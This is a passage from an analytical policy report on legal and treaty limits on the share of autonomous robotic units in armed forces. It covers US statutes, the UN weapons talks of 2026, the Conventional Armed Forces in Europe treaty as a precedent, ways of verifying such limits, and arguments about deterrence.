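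The committee's text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI and would create the separate robotics command, so the committee did not intend to keep the robotic force small. The Pentagon is planning its own command without waiting for that law, and a memo in early December set deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

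The House version is less specific. Section 1524 would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 to cover human responsibility, testing and intervention, but would let it decide most of the content. Section 1089 calls for doctrine on "unmanned autonomous systems" and formations of them, which comes close to describing robotic combat units. Its only safeguard is that their use must meet safety and legal requirements.

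The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. A motion to begin Senate debate on that chamber's own version had failed on 14 July, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Democrats opposed beginning debate because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

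Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. The Senate's wording is still only a committee proposal, and negotiators could weaken or drop it.

Congress has not settled on a definition of an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of agreement on the term a critical gap. Kelly's Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. Another bill, S. 4656, uses similar words but explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises. Under a share cap using that definition, supervised swarms would count as autonomous.

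### Laws that set the make-up of forces

Congress has once written a robotic share into law, as a minimum. Section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001, passed in 2000, set a goal for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" to make up a third of operational deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, by 2010 and a third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. In 2006, in Section 941 of the fiscal 2007 act, Congress told the Pentagon to adopt a policy that favoured unmanned systems. Anyone proposing a new crewed system would have to certify that an unmanned one could not do the job.

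The armed forces missed both targets. The Pentagon ended its joint programme for unmanned combat aircraft in 2006 and cancelled Future Combat Systems, an army programme that included armed robotic vehicles, in 2009. The law set no penalty for missing the targets, and the technology was not ready. The targets still show that legislators can write a workable fraction when they specify which class of equipment to count, since "a third of ground combat vehicles" is much easier to check than a third of an army's combat power.

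Other force-structure laws are binding. Section 8062 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, requires the navy to have at least 11 operational aircraft carriers, including any that are temporarily unavailable for routine maintenance. The navy planned to retire the *Enterprise* in 2012, several years before its replacement would be ready, so it asked Congress for permission to operate ten, and Congress passed a temporary exception. The navy might have been less careful to comply if the law had covered something easier to hide.

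Congress also sets minimum numbers of air force fighters, and Section 131 of the committee's text of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would modify those minimums. Section 1251 mentions keeping about 28,500 American troops in South Korea, but only as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force.

Laws that set minimum force sizes could limit robots indirectly. A law that required an army to maintain 60 infantry battalions of human soldiers would keep people in the army who could refuse orders, and officials would not have to decide what counted as a robot. But the robotic force could still grow beside those battalions.

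Laws on troop numbers also leave out autonomous robots. Under Section 115 of Title 10 of the US Code, Congress authorises the number of active-duty personnel in each service every year, and the services cannot receive money for personnel without that authorisation. The army's authorised number for fiscal 2025 was 442,300. The defence secretary can exceed an authorised number by up to 3 percent. Because the law counts only people, the army could add 100,000 autonomous vehicles without coming closer to its limit.

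Congress could use these figures to cap the robotic share of the force by tying the number of robotic units to the number of soldiers. If it allowed one autonomous battalion for every 10,000 active-duty soldiers, an army of 442,300 could have 44. The law would have to count the soldiers actually serving, because an army that recruits too few people can fall well below the authorised figure.

The existing rule most like a share cap concerns repairs. Section 2466 of Title 10 bars each military department from spending more than 50 percent of its depot maintenance money (for major overhauls of weapons and equipment) on outside contractors. Congress wanted to keep a government workforce that could do this work in a war. The Pentagon must report the percentages to Congress each year, with projections for the current and following years. The defence secretary can waive the limit for national security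 but must notify Congress of the reasons and cannot delegate the decision.

The repair law has nearly everything a cap on robots would need: a percentage, a defined total, annual reports and a way to make exceptions. But even a simple percentage is hard to verify. Government Accountability Office reviews in the early 2000s repeatedly found errors and omissions in the services' figures, although the services had to count only money. Spending would also be a poor measure of robotic strength, because small drones are so cheap. And if Congress copied the law's broad waiver, a president could use it to exceed the cap shortly before a coup.

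### Consent to a standing army

Fear that a ruler might use an army at home has shaped English and American law for centuries. King James II enlarged the English army in the 1680s and commissioned Catholic officers despite a law against it. After his overthrow, the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal to raise or keep "a standing army within the kingdom in time of peace" without Parliament's consent.

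Parliament backed this rule with control over military discipline. The Mutiny Act of 1689 let the army punish mutiny and desertion by court martial, but only for a few months, so the Crown had to keep asking Parliament to renew it. British armed forces law still expires unless Parliament renews it. If it lapsed, commanders would lose their legal power to punish soldiers who disobeyed, which would be a serious problem for a human army. Robots do not need the threat of a court martial to obey, so a government with a robotic force would lose much less if Parliament refused to renew the law.

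The US Constitution limits the army through its funding. Article I lets Congress raise and support armies but forbids any appropriation for that purpose to last longer than two years. Alexander Hamilton defended this in *Federalist* No. 26 as a way to make Congress debate, at least once every two years, whether to keep an army. In practice Congress usually decides on the funding every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft for fiscal 2027, would provide about $56.1 billion for the army's active-duty personnel for that year alone.

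Government lawyers have read the two-year limit narrowly. In 1904 the solicitor general concluded that it applied only to supporting armies in the strict sense, not to "the various means which an army may use in military operations". The attorney general relied on that opinion in 1948 when he saw no legal objection to giving the air force money for military aircraft with no deadline for spending it. Congress now commonly gives the services three years to commit money for weapons.

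On this reading of the Constitution, the president must ask Congress for soldiers' pay at least every two years, but Congress could fund robots for a decade in a single vote. Replacing soldiers with robots would therefore reduce the share of army spending subject to the two-year limit. Congress would keep some influence because the robots would need fuel, spare parts and technicians, but they could fight for some time after the money stopped. Congress could restore the old check by making all money for autonomous units expire after a year or two.

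### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is up to two years in prison. The act originally covered the army and now also covers the air force, navy, marines and Space Force. It applies to anyone who "willfully uses any part" of these forces, which presumably includes their machines.

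The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to send troops into a state when the state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also act without a request if unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state cannot or will not protect them. These conditions are broad, and the president decides whether they are met. The Posse Comitatus Act also does not apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command.

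Courts have sometimes enforced these limits. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy National Guard troops in Illinois while a legal challenge continued. He had relied on a law that lets the president call up the Guard when "regular forces" cannot execute federal law. The Court thought this probably meant the regular military, so the law would apply only where the military could legally execute federal law. The government had not shown that the military could do so in Illinois. The case took weeks, and a takeover might take far less time.

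The act's deterrent effect depends partly on how many people a president needs to carry out an order. Apparently nobody has ever been convicted under it, but a colonel ordered to clear a legislature still has to consider the risk of prison. A president has less to fear, because in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that this would protect a president who organised a military coup, but the majority dismissed that reading as fearmongering. A president can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes. If robots replaced soldiers, fewer people would have reason to fear the act, and the president would have fewer accomplices to pardon.

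### Whether Congress could impose a cap

No court has ruled on a limit like a share cap. The U.S. Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for "the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces." The older cases suggest that Congress decides what the force consists of and the president directs it. In *Fleming v. Page* (1850), Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the president directs the forces "placed by law at his command."

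The most influential modern statement comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he defies a statute, because he can then rely only on constitutional authority that Congress cannot take away. Jackson also wrote that Congress may decide how the government spends money on military procurement. A law capping the number of autonomous units the military may buy would fit that description well, as does the law setting a minimum number of aircraft carriers.

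A president would have a stronger case against a cap that affected operations. If wartime losses of soldiers forced the army to withdraw robotic units from the front to stay under the cap, the president could argue that Congress was directing a campaign. Drafters could reduce that risk by limiting purchases and software conversions, which happen before a battle, and by giving the army time to get back under the cap after losses.

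A limit on how many robotic units each commander may direct would be harder to defend than a cap on the whole force, because it would control how the president gives orders. Congress imposed a similar restriction in 1867, when it required President Andrew Johnson, whom it distrusted, to send all orders for military operations through the general of the army, Ulysses Grant. Johnson signed the law under protest, and the House later impeached him partly for allegedly trying to evade it. The Senate never voted on that charge and Congress later repealed the rule, so its validity remained unsettled.

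When Congress reorganised the military in 1986, it let the president change the chain of command. Section 162 of Title 10 sends orders from the president through the defence secretary to the combatant commanders "unless otherwise directed by the President." A similar exception would defeat a limit on the robots under each commander, because the president could use it to take direct control of them all. Congress might do better to regulate the robots' software under its power to make rules for the forces. For example, it could require that no robotic unit accept an order without confirmation from its own commander. A president could object to that too, though it resembles Congress's existing military code, which requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders.

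### How Congress could enforce it

A president would probably veto a serious cap, so supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override the veto, or would have to attach the cap to a law the president wanted. The annual defence act is the obvious choice. Congress has enacted that act over a veto only once, when it overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 act.

The strongest means of enforcement would be for Congress to forbid spending on autonomous units above the cap. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who knowingly and willfully spend money that Congress has not provided can go to prison for up to two years. Contractors would also hesitate to deliver machines if they might not get paid.

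But the penalties have seldom deterred anyone. In 2014 the Obama administration transferred five Guantanamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. It did not give Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken both the notice requirement and the Antideficiency Act, but no official was prosecuted. The administration argued that the requirement would interfere with the president's constitutional duties when a soldier's life was at risk. A president who exceeded a cap on robots during a crisis would probably make a similar argument.

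U.S. courts would be reluctant to enforce limits on the makeup of the armed forces. After the Ohio National Guard killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, students asked the courts to supervise the Guard's training and weapons. The Supreme Court refused in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), describing decisions on the "composition, training, equipping, and control of a military force" as professional judgments overseen by the elected branches. A statutory cap would give judges a precise rule to apply, which the students did not have. Someone would still need the right to sue, and in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Court denied that right to individual members of Congress who complained that a law had weakened their votes.

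Criminal penalties, lawsuits and impeachment all take much longer than one night. A cap would therefore have to take effect years earlier, when the government is ordering robots and deciding how many human units to keep. An honest defence ministry would comply, and a dishonest one would at least need auditors, accountants and suppliers to stay silent. That is a weaker obstacle than an army whose soldiers might object, but it would be in place before the robots were built.

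### Germany and China

Article 87a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the budget to show the numerical strength of the armed forces and the main features of their organisation. A share cap could build on this rule. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approves the budget. The article does not mention robots, and governments have understood strength as the number of soldiers, but parliament could require the budget to list autonomous units as well.

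The same article limits military force at home. The government may use soldiers against organised and armed insurgents only if there is an imminent danger to the state or its democratic order and the police are not enough. The government must stop using them if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, demands it. This remedy is faster than any in American law, but it works only if lawmakers can meet and vote and the forces obey.

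China has no comparable division of power. Its constitution places the armed forces under the Central Military Commission and makes the commission's chairman, currently Xi Jinping, responsible for its overall work. The National Defence Law, revised in 2020, puts the armed forces under the leadership of the Communist Party. It requires their size to suit the needs of protecting sovereignty, security and development interests, which supports having enough forces but sets no maximum for any kind. No independent court or legislature could enforce a domestic cap against the chairman, and foreign governments would have little reason to trust one without an international agreement that let them check compliance.

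## Treaties, numerical ceilings and verification

No treaty limits the share of armed forces made up of autonomous robots, and no government appears to have proposed one. For more than a decade, diplomats have mainly discussed how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and rarely how many they may own. Earlier treaties set numerical ceilings on other weapons, most ambitiously on tanks and aircraft in Europe at the end of the Cold War. A ceiling on robotic units would be harder to verify, because inspectors counting machines cannot see whether a person must approve each shot.

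### The UN talks of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days in all to draft "elements of an instrument", a phrase that could mean a treaty or a statement without legal force. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute.

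On 25 August, shortly before the experts finished, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), renewed their 2023 appeal for binding rules. They warned that the world was close to letting machines target people autonomously. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance*, they asked for bans and restrictions, but not a blanket ban.

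The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved draft resolution L.37 on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The resolution calls on the convention's parties to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Support has hardly changed in a year. The full Assembly adopted its earlier resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Such resolutions are not binding, and the countries best placed to build large robotic forces either opposed this one or abstained.

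The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

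About 100 countries had backed binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators then spent hours on the last night negotiating a few words. Ukraine, which has more reason than most countries to want such weapons, supported, or was at least open to, a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

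Some observers want to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, which requires consensus. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, in treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined. The same approach could produce strict rules on autonomous weapons. It would suit a numerical ceiling less well, because a ceiling would do little to reassure a country if its main rivals were not bound by it.

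### What the draft rules would restrict

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, an expert draft from December 2025, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and of any whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this control, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, make sure people can deactivate them in time, and prevent them from significantly changing their own missions.

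The draft does not limit how many autonomous weapons a state may own or what share of its forces they may form. Its two provisions that mention quantities would allow an army made up entirely of machines. Under the first, states should restrict the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, along with the duration and area of the operation. Under the second, a state may keep a "minimum quantity" of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but only for training and for developing countermeasures.

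The final report is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have mattered most to inspectors because it means someone can reconstruct why a machine fired.

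The report's definition could still help the drafters of a cap. The experts' chair explains, in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that normally has a pilot but can also find and attack targets alone would therefore probably count as autonomous. A drone that needed a software update to do so might not count until it received one. The definition also seems to exclude weapons that attack a specific group of targets that the attack's planners have chosen, such as a particular formation. A plotter who sent machines against one named garrison could therefore argue that they were not autonomous weapons.

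The ICRC wanted the experts to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that governments might also use such weapons in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. The ban would do more against a coup than anything in the agreed text, because machines that can attack only tanks and radars are of limited use against legislators. But the convention covers armed conflict, and the 2001 amendment that extended it to civil wars excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Its rules might therefore not apply if robots occupied a parliament without a battle.

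### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

The best precedent for a numerical limit is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. They wanted to prevent a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive, so they limited the equipment that an invading army would need. The ceilings applied between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance had the same ceiling, and a separate "sufficiency rule" aimed to keep any one country from holding more than about a third of the combined total:

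| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one country | Country's maximum share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 34% |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 38% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 38% |

The negotiators started from a proportion but wrote fixed numbers into the treaty. A country could therefore check its own compliance without knowing how many tanks other countries had, and it could not raise its limit by persuading an ally to buy more.

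They also defined equipment by features that an inspector could see or measure. A battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees. The definition did not mention a crew, so an uncrewed tank that met these criteria would have counted.

Every year each country told the others what equipment each unit had and where it was. Once the reductions were complete, the number of inspections a country had to accept each year was 15 percent of the number of units and facilities it had declared. Inspectors gave at least 36 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after they were in the country. They could also ask to search undeclared sites, but the country could refuse.

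The parties had 40 months to reduce their weapons to the ceilings, and by November 1995 they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. Inspectors watched as workers cut up tanks or blew them up. No other agreement has removed so many tanks, artillery pieces and other heavy weapons.

The Soviet Union had tried to reduce what it would have to destroy by moving tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before signing, where the ceilings did not apply. It then assigned three motorised rifle divisions to coastal defence and claimed they were exempt as naval forces. Western governments held up ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count the divisions' equipment. A government with a robotic force could make similar claims about machines that belonged to its police or a contractor. The Soviet case suggests that other parties can defeat such claims if they know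 about the machines and can still withhold something, such as ratification.

The treaty failed for political reasons more than technical ones. It set ceilings for two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. An adapted version, signed in 1999, replaced these with national and territorial ceilings, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In December 2007, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data and accepting inspections. The other parties knew this immediately but could not make Russia comply. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

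### Which features suit robotic units

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe used fixed national ceilings, yearly declarations and short-notice inspections, all of which would suit large robotic vehicles. It also set lower limits for particular regions, and a treaty on robots could do the same near borders or capitals. In 1992 the parties added ceilings on military personnel, which were politically but not legally binding. They then exchanged figures on both soldiers and machines, and a cap on the robotic share of forces would require both.

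Those personnel ceilings also support an argument by Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he says diplomats have treated a binding treaty as the only alternative to doing nothing, when political commitments can also influence states. A few countries could begin by publishing how many robotic units they have and promising not to exceed a stated number.

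The European system would not work for small drones. Its inspectors had no right to enter structures or open containers smaller than about two metres, which could not hold a tank or a gun but could hold hundreds of attack drones. Armies also use up small drones within days, so a yearly declaration would be out of date before anyone checked it. Deleting a drone's targeting software would not permanently remove it from the count, as destroying a tank does, because a technician could reinstall the software.

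The sufficiency rule compared one country's tanks with everyone's tanks, whereas a share cap compares a country's robots with the rest of its own forces. A share cap would therefore do little to reassure neighbours. Under a cap of 25 percent, a country with 300 other battalions could have 100 robotic ones, while a neighbour with 30 could have only 10. Rival states would probably negotiate over absolute ceilings, and each could add a share cap at home to guard against a coup.

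### Checking what the software can do

The easiest method is for inspectors to ignore software and count every armed machine with the sensors and computing power to operate alone, even if it currently has a pilot. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), list limits on the physical characteristics of AI-enabled weapons as one way to make an agreement verifiable. Inspectors could reliably count robotic tanks this way, but not simpler machines that might be fitted with a small computer a week after the inspection.

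Inspectors could instead ask to read the software. Few governments would let a rival do this, because the code could reveal how to jam or take over the weapon. At the experts' last session, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data. Even complete access might not be enough, because inspectors cannot reliably predict how a trained model will behave by reading it.

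A demonstration would reveal less about the design. The owner could fly a drone toward a practice target while inspectors cut its communications link to see whether it continued the attack. If it did, it would clearly be autonomous, but if it turned back, the owner might only have switched off its autonomous mode for the demonstration.

Counting personnel could expose some false claims that drones are remotely operated. A remotely operated force needs pilots, control stations and training schools, which are harder to hide than software. If a country declared 10,000 remotely operated drones but trained only 300 pilots, inspectors could reasonably question whether people would fly them all. The evidence would not be conclusive, since an army might keep most of its drones in reserve or expect each pilot to use up several in a day.

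A more technical approach is remote attestation, which computer companies already use to check servers and phones. A protected chip calculates a short code, called a hash, from the software on the machine and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one character of the software changes the hash, so an inspector who knows the approved version's hash can detect a change without reading the software. Attestation would not reveal a second computer that bypassed the protected one, and it would fail if the owner extracted the key. It also shows only that the software is the approved version, so someone must first establish that the approved version cannot fight alone.

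Inspectors could test a random sample of machines instead of the whole fleet. If 5 percent of the fleet has forbidden software, the chance of finding at least one violation among 60 randomly chosen machines is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 1 percent has it, inspectors need to test about 300 machines for the same chance. These figures assume that the test never misses a violation and that the owner does not prepare for the visit. The 36 hours' notice in the European treaty was too short to hide a tank division, but an owner could reinstall approved software on thousands of drones in that time.

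### Records of human control

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who work on arms control, proposed verifying a ban on autonomous weapons by having states prove that people had controlled the weapons they used. For each attack, the armed force would keep a secret record of what the operator saw and ordered, and give the record's hash to an international organisation. If another state later suspected that a machine had acted alone, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

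This would make it very hard to rewrite a record after an attack, and a missing record would be suspicious. A state could still invent a record before handing over the hash, so it would have to hand over the hash almost immediately. A genuine record also would not show whether the operator had made a real decision. In Rabechault and Zamora's article *'A moral red line'?*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks how supervision can ensure that operators use their own judgement and do not just approve whatever the machine recommends. An operator who clicked "approve" 500 times in an hour would leave 500 valid records, though their timing would suggest that the operator had not considered each decision properly.

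The proposal is much less useful for a cap than for a ban on use. A robotic force that has never fought has no attacks to record, so inspectors could not use the records to determine its size. Inspections after an incident would also come too late to stop a coup. They could still deter an officer who expected the coup to fail and did not want to leave evidence.

Newer research concentrates on the large computing centres where companies develop AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses thousands of advanced chips, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. The paper concludes that these could eventually provide strong verification, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. If they worked, they could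 help reveal that a state was training a large model to command robotic units. They would not show how many drones later carried a smaller model, because an onboard computer like the one reportedly found in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage is far too small and common to monitor this way.

Whistleblowers may be the most useful part of that work for verifying a cap. Inspectors can miss a forbidden mode hidden in software, but the engineers who wrote it know about it. Whistleblowers would become a less reliable source if AI wrote more of the software.

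### Breakout from civilian production

A rival could comply with a ceiling for years and then exceed it quickly. A treaty protects against such a breakout only if building or converting the extra machines takes longer than detecting the violation and responding. Under the European treaty, a country that wanted thousands more tanks would have needed years of production at factories that other governments could watch by satellite. Converting machines through software could take minutes, so a robotic ceiling would have to rely on slower physical steps such as fitting weapons.

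Factories can also make drones much faster than tanks. The Pentagon plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly 14,000 a month. At that rate, the 10,000 drones that Davidson guessed might be enough for a coup would take about three weeks to produce. Ukraine's government says the country made more than a million small drones in 2024, many from commercial parts, which works out to 10,000 in less than four days on average. Most drones in both cases need pilots, but a factory could fit some of them with autonomous software without building a new production line.

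Germany used civilian industry in a similar way after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles barred it from having an air force, so it trained military pilots in secret at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union and developed aircraft such as the Junkers Ju 52, an airliner that could also serve as a bomber. In 1935 it announced that it had an air force. Other governments had known about some of the violations for years but had not agreed on a response.

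Companies that make general-purpose robots are already seeking military customers. Common Dreams cites a *Financial Times* report that Foundation Future Industries, an American start-up, was in talks to supply the Israeli military with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for operations in Gaza's tunnels, possibly including combat. A treaty that counted only robots in military service would not cover robots of the same model working in warehouses.

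One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites to look for particular chemicals and equipment that could make them. A robot factory is harder to judge, because its lawful products may be identical to the forbidden ones until somebody adds a weapon. Inspectors might learn more by monitoring warheads, fuses and weapon mounts, which have few civilian uses. That could reveal preparations for a war against another army, but it would be less likely to reveal preparations for a coup, because a plotter could arm robots with rifles from an existing armoury.

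### Convincing rivals and convincing a legislature

A treaty would have to satisfy foreign governments, which want to know how many machines could attack them within a month and may not care who controls them. A domestic cap would have to satisfy the country's own legislature, which needs to know how many machines one person could direct immediately. Inspectors who confirmed that a country had stayed under its ceiling might therefore fully reassure its rivals but miss that its president had direct access to every robot.

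Domestic auditors could get much better access than foreign inspectors. They can hold security clearances, read source code and test the machines as often as they like, and a legislature can question engineers under oath. Courts can order the government or a supplier to produce documents, although judges often defer to the executive on military secrets. A legislature could also require suppliers to disclose a weapon's targeting functions and test results, and require the weapon to be reassessed after each software change. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies proposes both measures for African governments in allAfrica. The UN experts' draft leaves similar reviews to each state and does not provide for foreign inspectors to check them.

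A president cannot dismiss foreign inspectors or prosecute them for leaking. If a treaty required them to report their counts to the inspected country's legislature as well as to other governments, lawmakers would have a figure independent of their own defence ministry. They could then send their own auditors to examine the software on the machines the inspectors had counted. Without such a requirement, a rival government that discovered a president's hidden robotic guard might keep quiet, particularly if it expected to benefit from a coup.

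## Deterrence and competitiveness

A country deters an attack when its opponents expect to lose more by fighting than they would gain. Critics of limits on military robots argue that a cap would weaken deterrence, because a rival would know roughly how many robots the country could field and could build more of its own. The country might then prevent a coup but lose a war, and an occupying army would be no more likely than coup plotters to respect its constitution.

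### What an army would give up

Many armies cannot find enough soldiers, and robots could make up for some of the shortage. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google Cloud and Airbus Defence and Space, argues that fighting machines are becoming a demographic necessity for China, Russia and Germany. His commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, says that China's population will shrink by 250 million by 2050 and its workforce by at least a quarter, and puts Russia's dead and wounded in Ukraine at about 1.4 million. Germany has trouble finding enough volunteers to reach its NATO target of 260,000 soldiers and has passed legislation to prepare for a possible return to conscription.

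South Korea may have the hardest version of this problem, because it has unusually strong reasons both to replace soldiers and to keep them. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, largely because there are fewer young men to conscript. At a workshop held by RSIS, a Singaporean research school, speakers named demography among the main influences on military AI in South Korea and Japan (*AI and Regional Security Workshop*, 2026). The case for keeping soldiers is strong because a South Korean president sent troops into the legislature in 2024.

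Some countries can still recruit enough people to end a shortage of troops. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) says the army faced a recruitment crisis when the government took office, and credits better pay and housing with a recovery. The navy and marines had 32,520 regulars on 1 April 2026, 1.1 percent more than a year earlier, but the House of Lords Library still describes the longer-term trend in Britain's trained strength as a decline. A cap on autonomous robots mainly costs money where higher pay attracts recruits, but it reduces the number of combat units where there are too few young people.

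Robots also save soldiers' lives. A capped army would have to send people on some missions that machines could do, and some of those people would die. A cap would have this effect whatever rivals did, and its supporters have to accept that. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), also argues that autonomous weapons make a country's threats more credible, because the country can carry them out without mobilising a large army.

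Autonomous machines can keep fighting when jamming cuts the link to a pilot, as Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports of drones in Ukraine. They also react faster than remotely operated machines because there is no delay between an operator's command and the machine's response. Altmann and Sauer, who want to ban these weapons, agree that they have this advantage in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), and also expect autonomous aircraft to fly manoeuvres that no human pilot could endure.

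Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, argue that future battles will move too fast for people to approve each decision. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, who said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall still thought people could supervise the machines. His objection applies to rules that require human approval for every shot, and a share cap doesn't require this. A capped army could let its permitted robots fight at full speed, but it would have fewer of them.

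### Rivals who might not hold back

Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, made the competitive argument in May 2026. He said that there must be a human in the loop but that Britain needed to be able to remove the human when necessary, because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and the government told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no intention of developing weapons without such involvement. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that Carns considered his position consistent with existing policy, and that other NATO members are having a similar debate.

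Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described the same pressure in March 2016. He said the United States would not let machines decide to kill, and would delegate authority only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded, in remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are," and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

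At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In that dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Governments want responsible restrictions, Brekelmans told Reuters, but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the summit's agreement. China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not sign it.

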